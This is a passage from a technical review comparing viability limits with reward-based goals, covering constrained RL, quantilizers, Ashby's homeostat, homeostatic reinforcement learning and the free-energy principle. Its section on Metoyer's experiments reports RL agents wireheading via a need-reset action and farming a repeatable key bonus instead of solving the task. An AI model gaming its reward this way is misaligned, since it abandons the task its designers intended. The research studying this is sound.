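A penalty can replace a limit of zero on expected cost, but generally not a higher limit. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, a system can stay safe or take an action that earns a reward and leads to failure. The limit on expected discounted cost is 0.01, and the best policy within it takes the risky action with a probability of 10%. If the limit is replaced by a penalty below 10, the best policy always takes the risky action, and if the penalty is above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every probability scores the same,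 so maximising the score doesn't single out 10%.

When chance makes some risk of failure unavoidable, the worst-case kernel is empty, and Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to distort the task. A budget may then be the only usable kind of limit.

### Goals that no reward can rank

Suppose a driver has to pass two stretches of road and may use either side, as long as it is the same side on both. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for driving on the left or right of the first stretch, and L₂ and R₂ those for the second. If both acceptable drives have the best total, M, then L₁ + L₂ = R₁ + R₂ = M. The two drives that switch sides have totals L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂, which together add up to 2M. Neither total can exceed M, so both must equal M. Any rewards that make both acceptable drives optimal therefore make switching sides optimal too.

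Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks of this kind. A Markov reward depends only on the present state and action, so it can't reflect which side the driver used earlier. Their simplest example is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting some sets had no matching reward. They give an efficient method for finding a reward when one exists. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes, the result concerns rewards defined on the same states as the environment. If the state also recorded the driver's first choice, a penalty for switching sides would be enough.

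Staying within K avoids this problem. With a reward of 0 for safe steps and a penalty for leaving, every policy that stays in K scores 0 and every other policy scores less. A Markov reward can therefore express the set of safe policies, as long as safety is the only requirement.

The trouble returns when a limit comes with something to maximise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including imperfect ones, because training rarely finds the best policy. Take four taxi drivers and a limit of 10 crashes per 10,000 trips:

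| Driver | Crashes per 10,000 trips | Earnings per trip |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 62 |
| B | 100 | 50 |
| C | 10 | 40 |
| D | 5 | 39.5 |

A and B both break the limit, so B should rank higher because it crashes less. C and D both meet the limit, so C should rank higher because it earns more. B scores higher than A only if the penalty per crash is above 1,200, and C scores higher than D only if it is below 1,000, so no single penalty ranks both pairs correctly.

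Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if it is equivalent to a weighted sum of those rewards. It therefore can't express the goal of maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another, except in special cases such as when every policy meets the minimum. Nor can it express a ranking by the number of thresholds met, which is close to what the fishery's managers wanted. This does not contradict Massiani and colleagues, who require the reward to get only the best policies right, not the whole ranking.

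In their position paper *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) make a related argument about advanced AI systems. A single reward lets a helpful answer make up for a breach of privacy, and they think some requirements should not be open to such trade-offs. They see working out which requirements apply in a given situation as the harder problem.

Skalse and Abate also study modal tasks, which concern what must remain possible. Suppose a driver must always be able to get back to the depot but need not go there. In a known road network, an engineer can list every combination of place and fuel level from which the depot is within reach, and penalise leaving that set. If a bridge closes, the list is wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that for every modal task and every known environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking, but no single reward does so in all environments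 unless the task does not really depend on the environment.

Viability theory can naturally express this limit as staying in the depot's capture basin, the set of states from which the driver can get back. When the bridge closes, the goal stays the same, but someone has to compute the basin again. That requires a model of the roads, which many reinforcement learning methods are meant to do without.

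### Aiming for an average

Some researchers design agents that do not maximise at all. SatisfIA, a project on such designs for AI, gives the agent an aspiration, which is a target for the expected total of some quantity. In its basic form, the algorithm works like this:

1. For every state and every action, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that are still possible.
2. Move the aspiration to the nearest value that each action makes possible.
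3. Choose one action whose value is at or below the aspiration and one whose value is at or above it, and pick between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the aspiration.
4. When the next state is known, set a new aspiration at the same relative position within the range that is now possible, and repeat.

Suppose a delivery driver aims for an average of 9 parcels. Staying near the office allows 0 to 3 parcels, and a long tour allows 12 to 30, so the closest the driver can get to 9 is 3 near the office or 12 on a long tour. Choosing the long tour two times in three gives an average of 9.

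A mountain road is equally likely to be open or closed. The driver can deliver 12 to 24 parcels if it is open and 0 to 6 if it is closed, so the possible averages run from 6 to 15. An aspiration of 9 is a third of the way along that range. The driver can meet it by taking this road every time and aiming a third of the way along each range, which means 16 parcels if the road is open and 2 if it is closed, an average of 9.

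The project's researchers prove that the method hits its target if the target is possible at the start, the agent's model of the world is correct, and the task is finite with no repeated states. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the idea to several quantities and uses ranges instead of single targets. With one quantity, the algorithm shifts the range until it lies within what an action makes possible, and shrinks it if it is too wide to fit. If the driver aims for 8 to 10 parcels, the range becomes 1 to 3 for staying near the office and 12 to 14 for the long tour.

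Many policies usually meet an aspiration, and the designer can choose safer ones, such as those that change the environment less. That choice matters because a target for the average alone permits extreme behaviour. In the project's own cautionary example, an agent that has to return the world's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could do so by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

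An aspiration is therefore closer to a budget than to a viability constraint. The aspiration and the constraint agree when the quantity is the number of crashes and the target is exactly zero, because the average can be zero only if no crash ever happens.

A quantilizer limits maximisation in another way. It takes a set of ordinary behaviours, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Suppose a designer has 10,000 recorded human drives and wants a quick one. With q = 10%, the quantilizer picks at random from the 1,000 fastest. If 5 of the 10,000 drives ended in a crash, at most 5 of the fastest 1,000 did, so the risk of a crash is at most ten times the human rate. A maximiser would take the fastest drive, which might be one of the five that crashed.

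This bound needs no model of the car and no viability kernel, but it weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each decision separately. With q = 50% and ten decisions, the risk of a particular disastrous sequence can grow by a factor of 1,024. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but there are usually far too many plans to rank. According to the 2024 paper, changing how its algorithm passes the range on to the next state makes the algorithm behave like a quantilizer when there is a single quantity.

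### A driver who is already safe

In the exact, deterministic case, a penalty with no other reward gives the same safe states as the viability kernel. Every safe drive scores 0, so the driver is also free to choose any action the regulation map allows. Small errors in the learned values are enough to remove this freedom. If a trained network estimates the value of cruising at −0.001 and that of gentle braking at −0.002, a maximiser always cruises, although both are safe.

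The difference is larger when crashes depend on chance. Suppose a trip carries a crash risk of 2 in a million at 50 km/h, 1 in a million at 40 km/h, and none if the car stays in the garage. A limit of 1 in 100,000 permits all three, so a driver at 50 km/h has nothing to correct. A driver who maximises the probability of never crashing has to leave the car in the garage. A reward for arriving would get the car back on the road, but its speed would then depend on the size of that reward, not on the limit.

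## Ashby's homeostat and learning agents with bodily needs

A designer sets the limits for a driver trained by reward, but a living body usually stays within its limits without a designer. In the 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby tried to explain how living things do this, and built a machine to show that his explanation could work.

### A machine that rewires itself

Ashby's homeostat was a machine with four identical units, each with a pivoting magnet on top. Each magnet's position set the strength of an electric current that ran to all four units and pushed their magnets one way or the other. With some wiring settings the magnets came to rest near the middle of their range, and with others they swung to the ends.

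When a magnet moved too far from the middle, a stepping switch in its unit changed the strength and direction of the incoming currents. Ashby took the values for the switch from a table of random numbers, so a new setting was no more likely to help than any other. The switch kept stepping until the magnet came back. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which gives 390,625 combinations.

In his 1952 book *Design for a Brain*, Ashby uses the homeostat's magnets to represent an animal's essential variables, quantities such as body temperature that must stay within limits if the animal is to survive. He called a system ultrastable if it changes its own wiring whenever an essential variable passes a limit and leaves the wiring alone otherwise. He tested the homeostat by reversing one of its connections while it was running. The magnets moved past their limits, and the switches changed the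 wiring until the magnets stayed within limits with the connection still reversed.

A single magnet is enough to show the principle. Let x be its position, with limits at −1 and 1, and suppose a steady push moves it to the right:

x' = ax + 1

The number a represents the machine's wiring. If a is −2, the magnet settles at 0.5. If a is −0.5, it heads for 2 and passes the limit at 1. If the machine then draws a new value of a at random between −4 and 4, any value below −1 brings the magnet back, so three draws in eight succeed on average.

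This machine has no setpoint. With a = −4 the magnet settles at 0.25, and with a = −1.1 it settles at 0.91, close to the limit. The machine keeps either value because it only checks whether the magnet has passed a limit. The magnet converges to a point, but that point depends on which wiring the machine ended up with. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter compared the homeostat to a cat by the fire that stirs only when something disturbs it.

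Random rewiring is slow in large systems. If 20 parts each have an even chance of a good setting and all must be right at the same time, the search takes about a million tries on average. If each part keeps a good setting once it finds one, the search takes about six rounds. Ashby therefore argued that a brain must consist of loosely connected parts that can adapt separately.

The homeostat also rewires itself only after a variable has passed a limit. That is fatal if the limit is the edge of survival, so the limit that triggers rewiring has to lie far enough inside the viability kernel to leave room for several failed attempts. A driver cruising at 20 m/s who began trying pedals at random 50 m from the wall would have 0.83 seconds to find the brake in time to stop.

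### Rocks, robots and cells

A rock on a beach also stays within limits, and for much longer than any animal. As with the capped bottle, one possible reply is that behaviour is purposeful only if there are states from which the system could either stay within its limits or leave them, depending on its control.

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo gave a more demanding version of this reply in 2005. He called a system adaptive if, when it is close enough to the boundary of what it can survive, it distinguishes changes that take it towards the boundary from changes that take it away, and acts to turn the first kind into the second. A person who feels cold and puts on a coat is doing this, whereas a rock does nothing different when it is about to crack.

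Under this definition, the house with a thermostat is a borderline case. The thermostat turns the heater on when the house is about to leave the temperature band, and the house would leave the band if someone disconnected the thermostat. But the band serves the occupants, and the thermostat doesn't depend on the house staying within it. Di Paolo was describing living things, whose limits come from their own need to keep producing themselves.

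The test is harder to apply to simple physical systems. A ball in a hollow that gets a push towards the rim slows down and rolls back, so its motion turns from outward to inward. Without the sides of the hollow, the ball would roll away, just as the house's temperature would leave its range without the thermostat. Anyone who counts only one of these as regulation has to say which part of the system is the regulator. Di Paolo's condition narrows down what counts as a control but does not settle it.

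In 2000 Ezequiel Di Paolo used simulated evolution to design robots that approached lights. The connections between a robot's artificial neurons changed only when a neuron's activity left a middle range. He then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, so that they moved away from the lights. Some of them rewired themselves and eventually approached the lights again. This worked because he had selected robots both for approaching lights and for keeping their neurons in range, so failing at the task tended to disturb the neurons. Without that link, a robot could have kept its neurons in range without approaching a light.

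Xabier Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert modelled the limits themselves in 2014. Their simulated cell has a metabolism that needs nutrients from outside, and it swims towards higher concentrations of them. At a given level of nutrients, the cell's internal states include a viable region, where its metabolism can keep going, and a precarious region, where it will die unless conditions improve. They call the change in conditions that would bring it back to the viable region the normative field. Behaviour counts as following a norm if its effects tend to go in the direction of that field.

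The fishery had a similar precarious region, where a stock of 0.35 shrinks under a catch of 0.24 a year unless the managers cut the catch by more than 0.0125. Under this scheme, unlike one with a single boundary, a cell can be doing badly before it dies, and can be better or worse at recovering. But Barandiaran and Egbert built in their cell's ability to swim up a gradient, so the model explains where the norm comes from better than how an organism comes to follow it.

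### Rewards made from needs

An animal can also learn from experience how to stay alive. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined reinforcement learning with the regulation of the body by defining reward in terms of needs. Each regulated variable h, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a setpoint h*. The drive is a measure of how far the body is from its setpoints:

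D = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

When n > m > 1, this reproduces several facts about appetite. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 3 units short of food and not thirsty lowers its drive from 9 to 4 by eating one unit of food, a reward of 5. If the animal is also 4 units short of water, the same food gives a reward of about 1.9. This fits evidence that one strong need weakens the appetite for things that satisfy another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

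If an agent adds up these rewards without discounting, all the intermediate drives cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Without discounting, the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive, whatever happened in between. An animal whose temperature falls 5 degrees below its setpoint and then recovers loses 25 and gains 25, so it has the same total as one that stayed warm throughout. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards. If the recovery comes an hour later and counts for 90% as much, the cold spell leaves a net loss of 2.5. They prove that with any such discount, the behaviour that maximizes reward also minimizes the discounted sum of drives.

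This theory defines goals as targets, and its formula contains no survival limits, so a fatal temperature only produces a larger drive. Keramati and Gutkin show in simulations that learning agents nevertheless tend to avoid extremes they have never visited, because they take small steps and each step away from the setpoint is punished. But of 100,000 simulated agents that started 30 units from the setpoint, the one that strayed furthest reached 61, which would have killed it if the fatal limit had been 60.

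The difference between limits and targets also leads to a testable prediction. Suppose an animal presses a lever for food, and the portion suddenly falls from 1 g to 0.125 g. In the older models that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, the animal presses only when its internal state falls below a threshold, so it moves straight from a steady slow rate to a steady fast one. In their own model, the animal tries to stay as close as possible to the setpoint, so it should first press in a temporary burst.

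Their agents can also act before anything has gone wrong, which the homeostat could not do. In an experiment they cite, animals received a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learns the same response, because warming up in advance keeps the later deviation small.

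An animal can't wait for digestion before it learns what was worth eating, so the theory assumes that the animal estimates the benefit from taste and smell. This would explain why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to press a key for water in the mouth but not for the same water delivered directly to the stomach. The estimate can also be wrong. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus T to the reward for each portion, and the simulated animal then settles above its setpoint. The cancellation also no longer limits the total reward, because every portion adds another T. Later work, such as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, uses neural networks in agents of this kind.

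### Agents that could reset their needs

Wireheading means that a learning agent interferes with its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal is meant to reward. An agent should gain little from this if the total reward from relieving needs can never exceed the starting drive. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether this limit protects an agent from wireheading.

The agents learned in small simulated grid worlds. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earned a reward of up to 1 for succeeding, and less if it took longer. It also had needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors, each of which grew by a fixed amount every step. Each need started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory,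 lowering the drive earned reward.

Some agents also had a reset action, which set all three needs to zero. Resetting at the start earns a reward of 0.75. The needs then grow again, which reduces the reward, and another reset only recovers that loss. An agent that fails the task therefore earns at most 0.75 in total, however often it resets, while one that resets once and then solves a typical layout by the shortest route earns about 1.7 before discounting.

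Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeated each setting 20 times with different random starts. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time at the end of training. PPO normally rescales its estimates of how good each action was, so Metoyer tried it with and without this rescaling.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
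|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Key and door | 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Key and door | 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Key and door | 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Key, door and ball | 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Agents with the reset solved the main task in 2 of 80 runs, while agents without it solved the task in 71 of 80. Metoyer also compared the rewards for solving and cheating by finding the shortest solution to 200 layouts of each task and adding up the rewards. With the reset available, the best solutions that Metoyer tried earned at least 1.46 on every layout after discounting, while the agents that failed earned about 0.7.

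The agents did not end up pressing the reset obsessively, although some went through a phase of heavy pressing. With rescaling on, after 200,000 of the 2 million training steps, the typical agent pressed it on 25% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 71% when they grew faster. By the end of training, the agents' choices were close to random. They pressed the reset on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when needs grew faster, compared with 14% for an agent that picks among the seven actions at random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Their average drive still stayed below 0.05.

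Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that near-random behaviour already satisfies the needs. The arithmetic supports this, since a need takes 80 steps to rise from zero to 0.5 at the slower growth rate, and the chance that a random agent goes that long without a press is about 4 in a million. Pressing also removes the guidance the needs would otherwise give. At the start, picking up the key relieves a need of 0.5 and gives a reward of about 0.25, but ten steps after a reset the reward is about 0.004.

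That loss of guidance may be the whole explanation when rescaling is off, because agents trained on the task reward alone then solved the task in none of their 20 runs. With rescaling on, agents trained on the task reward alone solved it in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs and a reset solved it in only 1 of 20, so having resettable needs was worse than having no needs. Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards for pressing drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

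A large enough charge for each press fixed the problem. With a charge of 0.01 the agents solved 3 of 20 runs, and with a charge of 0.1 they solved all 20, although they learned more slowly than agents without the reset. In a smaller version of the task, Metoyer calculated that pressing stops being worthwhile at a charge of about 0.011. Metoyer did not test any charge between 0.01 and 0.1, so we don't know where in that range the agents began to succeed reliably.

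### The predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of tests, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. One failed hypothesis was that agents would keep pressing at a charge of 0.1, with about 3 of 20 runs solved. Another was that agents with the reset would partly learn the task and then lose it. Only 7 of the 77 runs that reached the goal and later failed did so in this way. Most of the others had reached the goal by chance and never learned how.

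Several predictions were about agents without a reset. Some of these agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. In the main task, this was more common when needs grew faster, and 18 of 20 runs showed it at a growth rate of 1/30. Metoyer expected the same pattern in the second task, with 12 of 20 runs showing the behaviour at the fastest rate, but none did. A formula for how tempting the behaviour should be wrongly implied that heavier discounting would make it rarer. The behaviour appeared in 7 of 10 runs with or without heavier discounting.

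The habit was a poor way to earn reward. While the agent kept one need low, the other two rose almost to their maximum, and total rewards were between −1.5 and −1.3. The resetting agents, by contrast, collected nearly all the reward that their needs could give.

Metoyer had also expected growing needs to make an agent solve the task sooner. The typical agent whose needs grew at 1/160 first solved it after about 312,000 steps of training, compared with about 283,000 when needs didn't grow. The benefit of having needs seems to have come from one-off rewards for finding the key and the door, which the designer had chosen because they lead to the goal.

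The study covers two tasks and one algorithm with nearly fixed settings. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages an agent to keep exploring, which matters because the failing agents behave almost at random. The times at which Metoyer fixed the predictions are also self-reported.

### Homeostatic goals for AI

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has argued for building homeostatic goals into AI systems. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) starts from the fact that too much of a biological good harms what it normally benefits. For example, someone who keeps eating to avoid hunger ends up ill. If an agent's reward rises up to a target and falls beyond it, the agent has no reason to continue past the target, and once all its needs are met it can stop acting.

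For goals with no natural upper limit, such as earning money, they recommend diminishing returns, so that each further unit is worth less. Both ideas are meant to stop an agent from sacrificing one objective to another. Suppose an agent can leave two needs each 3 units off target, or leave one 6 units off and the other exactly on target. The deviations add up to 6 either way, so an agent that simply adds them has no preference. If it squares them first, the totals are 18 and 36, and it prefers the balanced outcome.

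This is softer than a viability constraint, because a large deviation brings a heavy penalty but an agent can still accept it in exchange for other gains. Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö have built a set of gridworlds, simulated boards on which agents move from square to square, to test for mistakes such as overshooting a bounded need or using up a shared resource.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose removed the board and gave similar problems to two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. At each step the model received the current levels and its last rewards and answered with a number. They ran each 100-step test ten times per model.

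With a single need, both models largely succeeded. The level drifted at random, slightly downwards on average, and the model could raise it by eating or wait for it to fall. There was no penalty within 10 units of the target. With two independent needs, each the same easy task as before, the models often failed. In one run GPT-4o mini managed both needs for about 40 steps, then kept eating for one of them until that level was 227 units above target. In another it ate steadily larger portions, reaching 325 units a step, and the level ended 10,978 units above target. At an average drift of about 1 unit a step, the level would have taken roughly 11,000 steps to fall back to the target.

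They found milder problems in a task that resembles the fishery. The model harvested potatoes from a stock of at most 20, which regrew faster when more was left. Under their growth rule, a full stock can supply 5 potatoes per step forever. In one run GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up and then repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too many.

In a fourth test, two models divided 10 units a step between two goals with diminishing returns, and both models tended to put everything into one goal. One run of Claude 3.5 Haiku ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. By then, one more unit for the neglected goal was worth about seven times as much as one more for the other. Telling the models to balance the two goals reduced the problem but did not remove it.

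Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the failures as systematic, but they report no overall failure rates, and some runs went well from start to finish. The rewards also complicate the result, because the models were told to aim for the best rewards and received a positive reward for every unit they ate, as well as penalties for missing the target. In the run with the huge portions, the last large meal brought a reward of 325 for eating and a penalty of about 110,000 for being too full. The penalty far outweighed the reward, but a model that responded only to the reward would have kept eating. They leave open whether the models would behave differently if they saw only the levels.

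### The learner or the goal

In both sets of experiments, agents failed at goals that were easy to meet. In Metoyer's tasks, the best behaviour under the reward solves the task, so the failure comes from how PPO learns. The language models were not trained on their task, so their failure has a different source. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy the pattern of their own earlier answers, or may fall back on maximisation when unsure, but they did not test either explanation.

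Neither result is evidence that agents with bounded goals would seek extreme outcomes, but Metoyer's experiments show a weakness in using needs to guide behaviour. The resetting agents succeeded at staying within limits, because their needs stayed low throughout, although the designer had used those needs only as a proxy for unlocking the door. Di Paolo's robots returned to the light because it was hard to stay within their internal limits without it. Resetting let Metoyer's agents keep their needs low without unlocking the door, until a 0.1 penalty made the shortcut not worth taking.

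The bound on the total still made a difference. For comparison, Metoyer trained agents with a fixed bonus for events such as picking up the key, which they could collect any number of times. All 20 runs learned to pick up the key repeatedly, about 297 times per episode, and earned about 77. Solving the task earns at most 1, so the best policy under that reward was to abandon the task. A better learning algorithm would only have found that policy sooner, whereas with the bounded needs it would have opened the door.

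## A living cell under the free-energy principle

Metoyer chose the simulated agents' needs, and people set the limits for the house and the fishery, but nobody chose the conditions a cell needs to stay alive. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to derive an organism's apparent goals solely from the fact that it persists. His result, the free-energy principle, is mainly meant to explain homeostasis, which *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes as actively keeping variables such as blood sugar within a preferred range. Friston represents that range with a probability distribution, whereas viability theory would use a set.

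Friston used to argue that living systems must keep their "surprise" low because they would disperse otherwise. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he called this argument somewhat tautological and reversed it, arguing that anything that exists and has a boundary will look as if it is keeping its surprise low.

### From persisting to inferring

The state x of a cell and its surroundings changes at a rate f(x) plus random noise. Friston assumes that this system is ergodic, which means that the share of time it spends in each region of states settles to a fixed value in the long run. That share is also the probability of finding the system there at a random moment, and p(x) is the corresponding probability density. The states with a high density are the system's characteristic states. A living thing's state keeps changing, but it returns again and again to a limited set of states.

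The surprisal of a state measures how untypical it is:

ℑ(x) = −ln p(x)

The unit is the nat. Suppose a person's temperature T follows a bell curve with a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its surprisal is then

ℑ(T) = (T − 37)² / (2 × 0.5²) + constant = 2(T − 37)² + constant

A temperature of 39 °C is therefore 8 nats more surprising than 37 °C. Since e⁸ is about 3,000, a temperature reading taken at a random moment is about 3,000 times more likely to be very close to 37 than very close to 39. The long-run average surprisal is the entropy of the distribution, so a system with low average surprisal spends its time in few states.

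The next step connects surprisal with motion. If p(x) no longer changes, the motion without the noise has the form

f(x) = −Γ∇ℑ(x) + Q∇ℑ(x)

apart from a correction term. Γ is the strength of the noise and ∇ℑ is the slope of the surprisal. The first part goes down the slope, towards more typical states. The second part circulates among equally surprising states, as a daily rhythm might. So on average the system looks as if it is reducing its surprisal.

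The formula is easy to check for one variable. Suppose the body pulls its temperature back toward 37 °C at a rate −k(T − 37). Noise of strength Γ then spreads the temperature around 37 °C with a variance of Γ/k, so the slope of the surprisal is (T − 37)k/Γ. Multiplying this by −Γ gives −k(T − 37), the original pull. The same calculation works for a jostled ball in a bowl of honey.

### The boundary and the guess

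To get from motion to something like perception, Friston needs a boundary. A Markov blanket is a set of states b that separates the inside from the outside statistically:

p(outside, inside | b) = p(outside | b) × p(inside | b)

Once the state of the Markov blanket is known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. For a cell, Friston identifies the blanket with the surface and the protein filaments beneath it. He divides it into sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, through which the inside influences the outside. He argues that a candle flame has no blanket, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern at its surface almost at once. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, argue that every living system has a blanket, often with smaller ones nested inside it.

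Friston then treats the internal states as if they stood for a guess q about the outside. The variational free energy combines the surprisal with the error of this guess:

F = ℑ(π) + D[ q ‖ p(outside | π) ]

Here π is the state of the cell together with its blanket. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(q/p) under q. It is zero if the guess matches the true probabilities and positive otherwise, so F is never less than the surprisal. The theory uses F because calculating the surprisal directly would take complete knowledge of the environment.

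Suppose the water around a cell is rich in nutrients 80% of the time, and a receptor on its surface is occupied 90% of the time in rich water and 10% in poor water. The receptor is then occupied 74% of the time overall. When it is empty, the surprisal is −ln 0.26, or 1.35 nats, and the chance that the water is rich is only 31%. If the cell's internal state still corresponds to an 80% chance of rich water, its free energy F is 1.86 nats. If the internal state changes to match 31%, F falls to 1.35. If the cell then swims until the receptor is occupied and updates its guess to match, F falls to 0.30. Friston calls this combination of better guesses and movements that reduce F active inference.

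Variational free energy is calculated from probabilities. *Control flow in active inference systems* (2023) points out that a cell also has to find thermodynamic free energy, which fuels its metabolism. The cell therefore can't reduce its variational free energy just by moving less, and has to predict which movements will lead to food.

Friston tested the idea on a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 particles that affected each other only at short range. After about 34 simulated minutes, he took the eight most interconnected particles as the inside of a system, found their blanket, and treated the remaining 82 as the outside. The activity of the inside predicted the movement of some outside particles. For five of them, the prediction was better than the best prediction in a control analysis that ran the outside backwards in time. When he stopped the blanket or the inside from influencing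 its neighbours, the structure fell apart.

The simulation shows that a cluster can hold together through its own interactions and stay correlated with things it doesn't touch. It is much weaker evidence that the cluster infers anything about those things. Friston compares the correlation to Huygens's pendulum clocks, which synchronized because they hung from the same beam.

### Typical temperatures and survivable ones

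Suppose a person can survive any body temperature from 30 to 42 °C. The bell curve and the limits then rate temperatures quite differently:

| Temperature | Surprisal above that of 37 °C | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 °C | 72 nats | yes |
| 36 °C | 2 nats | yes |
| 37 °C | 0 | yes |
| 39 °C | 8 nats | yes |
| 42 °C | 50 nats | yes, at the edge |
| 43 °C | 72 nats | no |

The person survives 31 °C and dies at 43 °C, yet both are equally surprising, because surprisal measures how rare a state is, not how dangerous it is. The density never reaches zero, so the body could in principle be at 43 °C, and in a true steady state it would later return to normal temperatures. Death doesn't fit into such a model because nobody returns from it. Friston accepts that real organisms are "only locally ergodic", meaning that ergodicity holds over some limited period of their lives.

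Low entropy doesn't guarantee survival either. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) points out that a system must have low entropy to stay in any small viability set, but a low-entropy system may be outside it. For example, if a freezer holds a corpse's temperature within a tenth of a degree, the distribution of that temperature has 1.6 nats less entropy than the living person's. The paper also gives a good reason to use entropy anyway. Biologists often know that an organism has limits without knowing exactly where they are, but they can estimate a density over its states by observing the organism.

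A viability constraint doesn't rank 36 °C above 39 °C when both are within the limits, while the bell curve has one best temperature and a pull towards it. This difference is partly due to the choice of a bell curve, since a density can also have several peaks or a flat top. If every temperature from 30 to 42 °C were equally likely and no other occurred, each would have a surprisal of ln 12, about 2.5 nats, and any temperature outside would have infinite surprisal. That density carries the same information as the set of allowed temperatures. But Friston's derivation uses smooth motion with normally distributed noise, which always leaves some chance of crossing an edge, so his systems can only approximate this flat density.

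A larger difference is that the density describes what a system does, while the viability kernel depends on what it could do. Someone who has always lived in the tropics but owns a good coat could survive a winter in Norway. Owning the coat changes which states are viable, but it doesn't affect the density until the person wears it. Friston's equations include active states, but these change as a fixed function of the other states, like a heater whose rule an engineer has already chosen. *Control Laws in Aging and Longevity* (2026), which applies viability theory to drugs against ageing, makes the connection exact. It uses a wider kernel that includes states from which the body can safely return to acceptable functioning. With no controls and unlimited time, that kernel becomes an ordinary basin of attraction.

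The ageing paper also shows why a long-run steady state is an awkward description of a life. A treatment that aimed at youth as an attractor would have to run development backwards, but ageing isn't development in reverse. The paper's target is therefore a region of acceptable function, which a body can stay in while it goes on changing. A growing child never goes back to its birth weight. The density of a child's weight is narrow over one day and very broad over eighteen years, so the surprisal of a given weight depends on the period chosen.

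Viability theory has a milder version of this problem, because no animal can stay within its limits forever. For mortal creatures, Aubin's persistent evolutions, which stay within the limits as long as possible, are more useful than the viability kernel.

### How many systems qualify

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found that Friston and his colleagues had used two definitions of a Markov blanket without showing that they agree. The first requires that the inside and the outside don't act on each other directly, and the second is the statistical definition above. Biehl and colleagues give examples of systems that meet only the first definition and others that meet only the second.

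A membrane can block direct influence between the fluids inside and outside it without separating them statistically. For example, a shock to the membrane can disturb both fluids, which keep moving after the membrane comes to rest. Their motions are then still correlated, even if we know the membrane's present state.

Biehl and colleagues' other main objection is to Friston's 2013 proof. Friston argued that because the cell's motion follows the slope of the free energy, the internal guess must match the true probabilities. But free energy has the same slope as surprisal whenever the error D is constant, even if D isn't zero. If the guess were always wrong by 10 nats, the cell would move in the same way. Biehl and colleagues show that the error can be as large as one likes, and that for some systems no guess that depends only on the internal states makes the equations work. They don't conclude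 that the general idea is worthless.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the conditions hold in the simplest systems that could qualify, linear ones with weak connections between the parts. Exact blankets appeared only for special combinations of parameters. The derivation also requires that the circulating part of the motion not link the inside with the outside, which held only when the interactions between the parts were symmetric. Most organisms act on their surroundings differently from the way their surroundings act on them, so they would usually fail this requirement. Aguilera and colleagues expect the conditions to hold even less often when connections are stronger, but they leave more complicated systems to later work.

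They found another problem, even in systems that meet the conditions. The mathematics describes the average motion of the inside and outside for a given state of the blanket. Friston and his colleagues had sometimes treated this as the motion of the average state, which is different. In one example with two variables, the average motion points away from the resting state while the system spirals into it. The two descriptions agreed, to a first approximation, only for a system without noise in which the agent observes its surroundings but never affects them.

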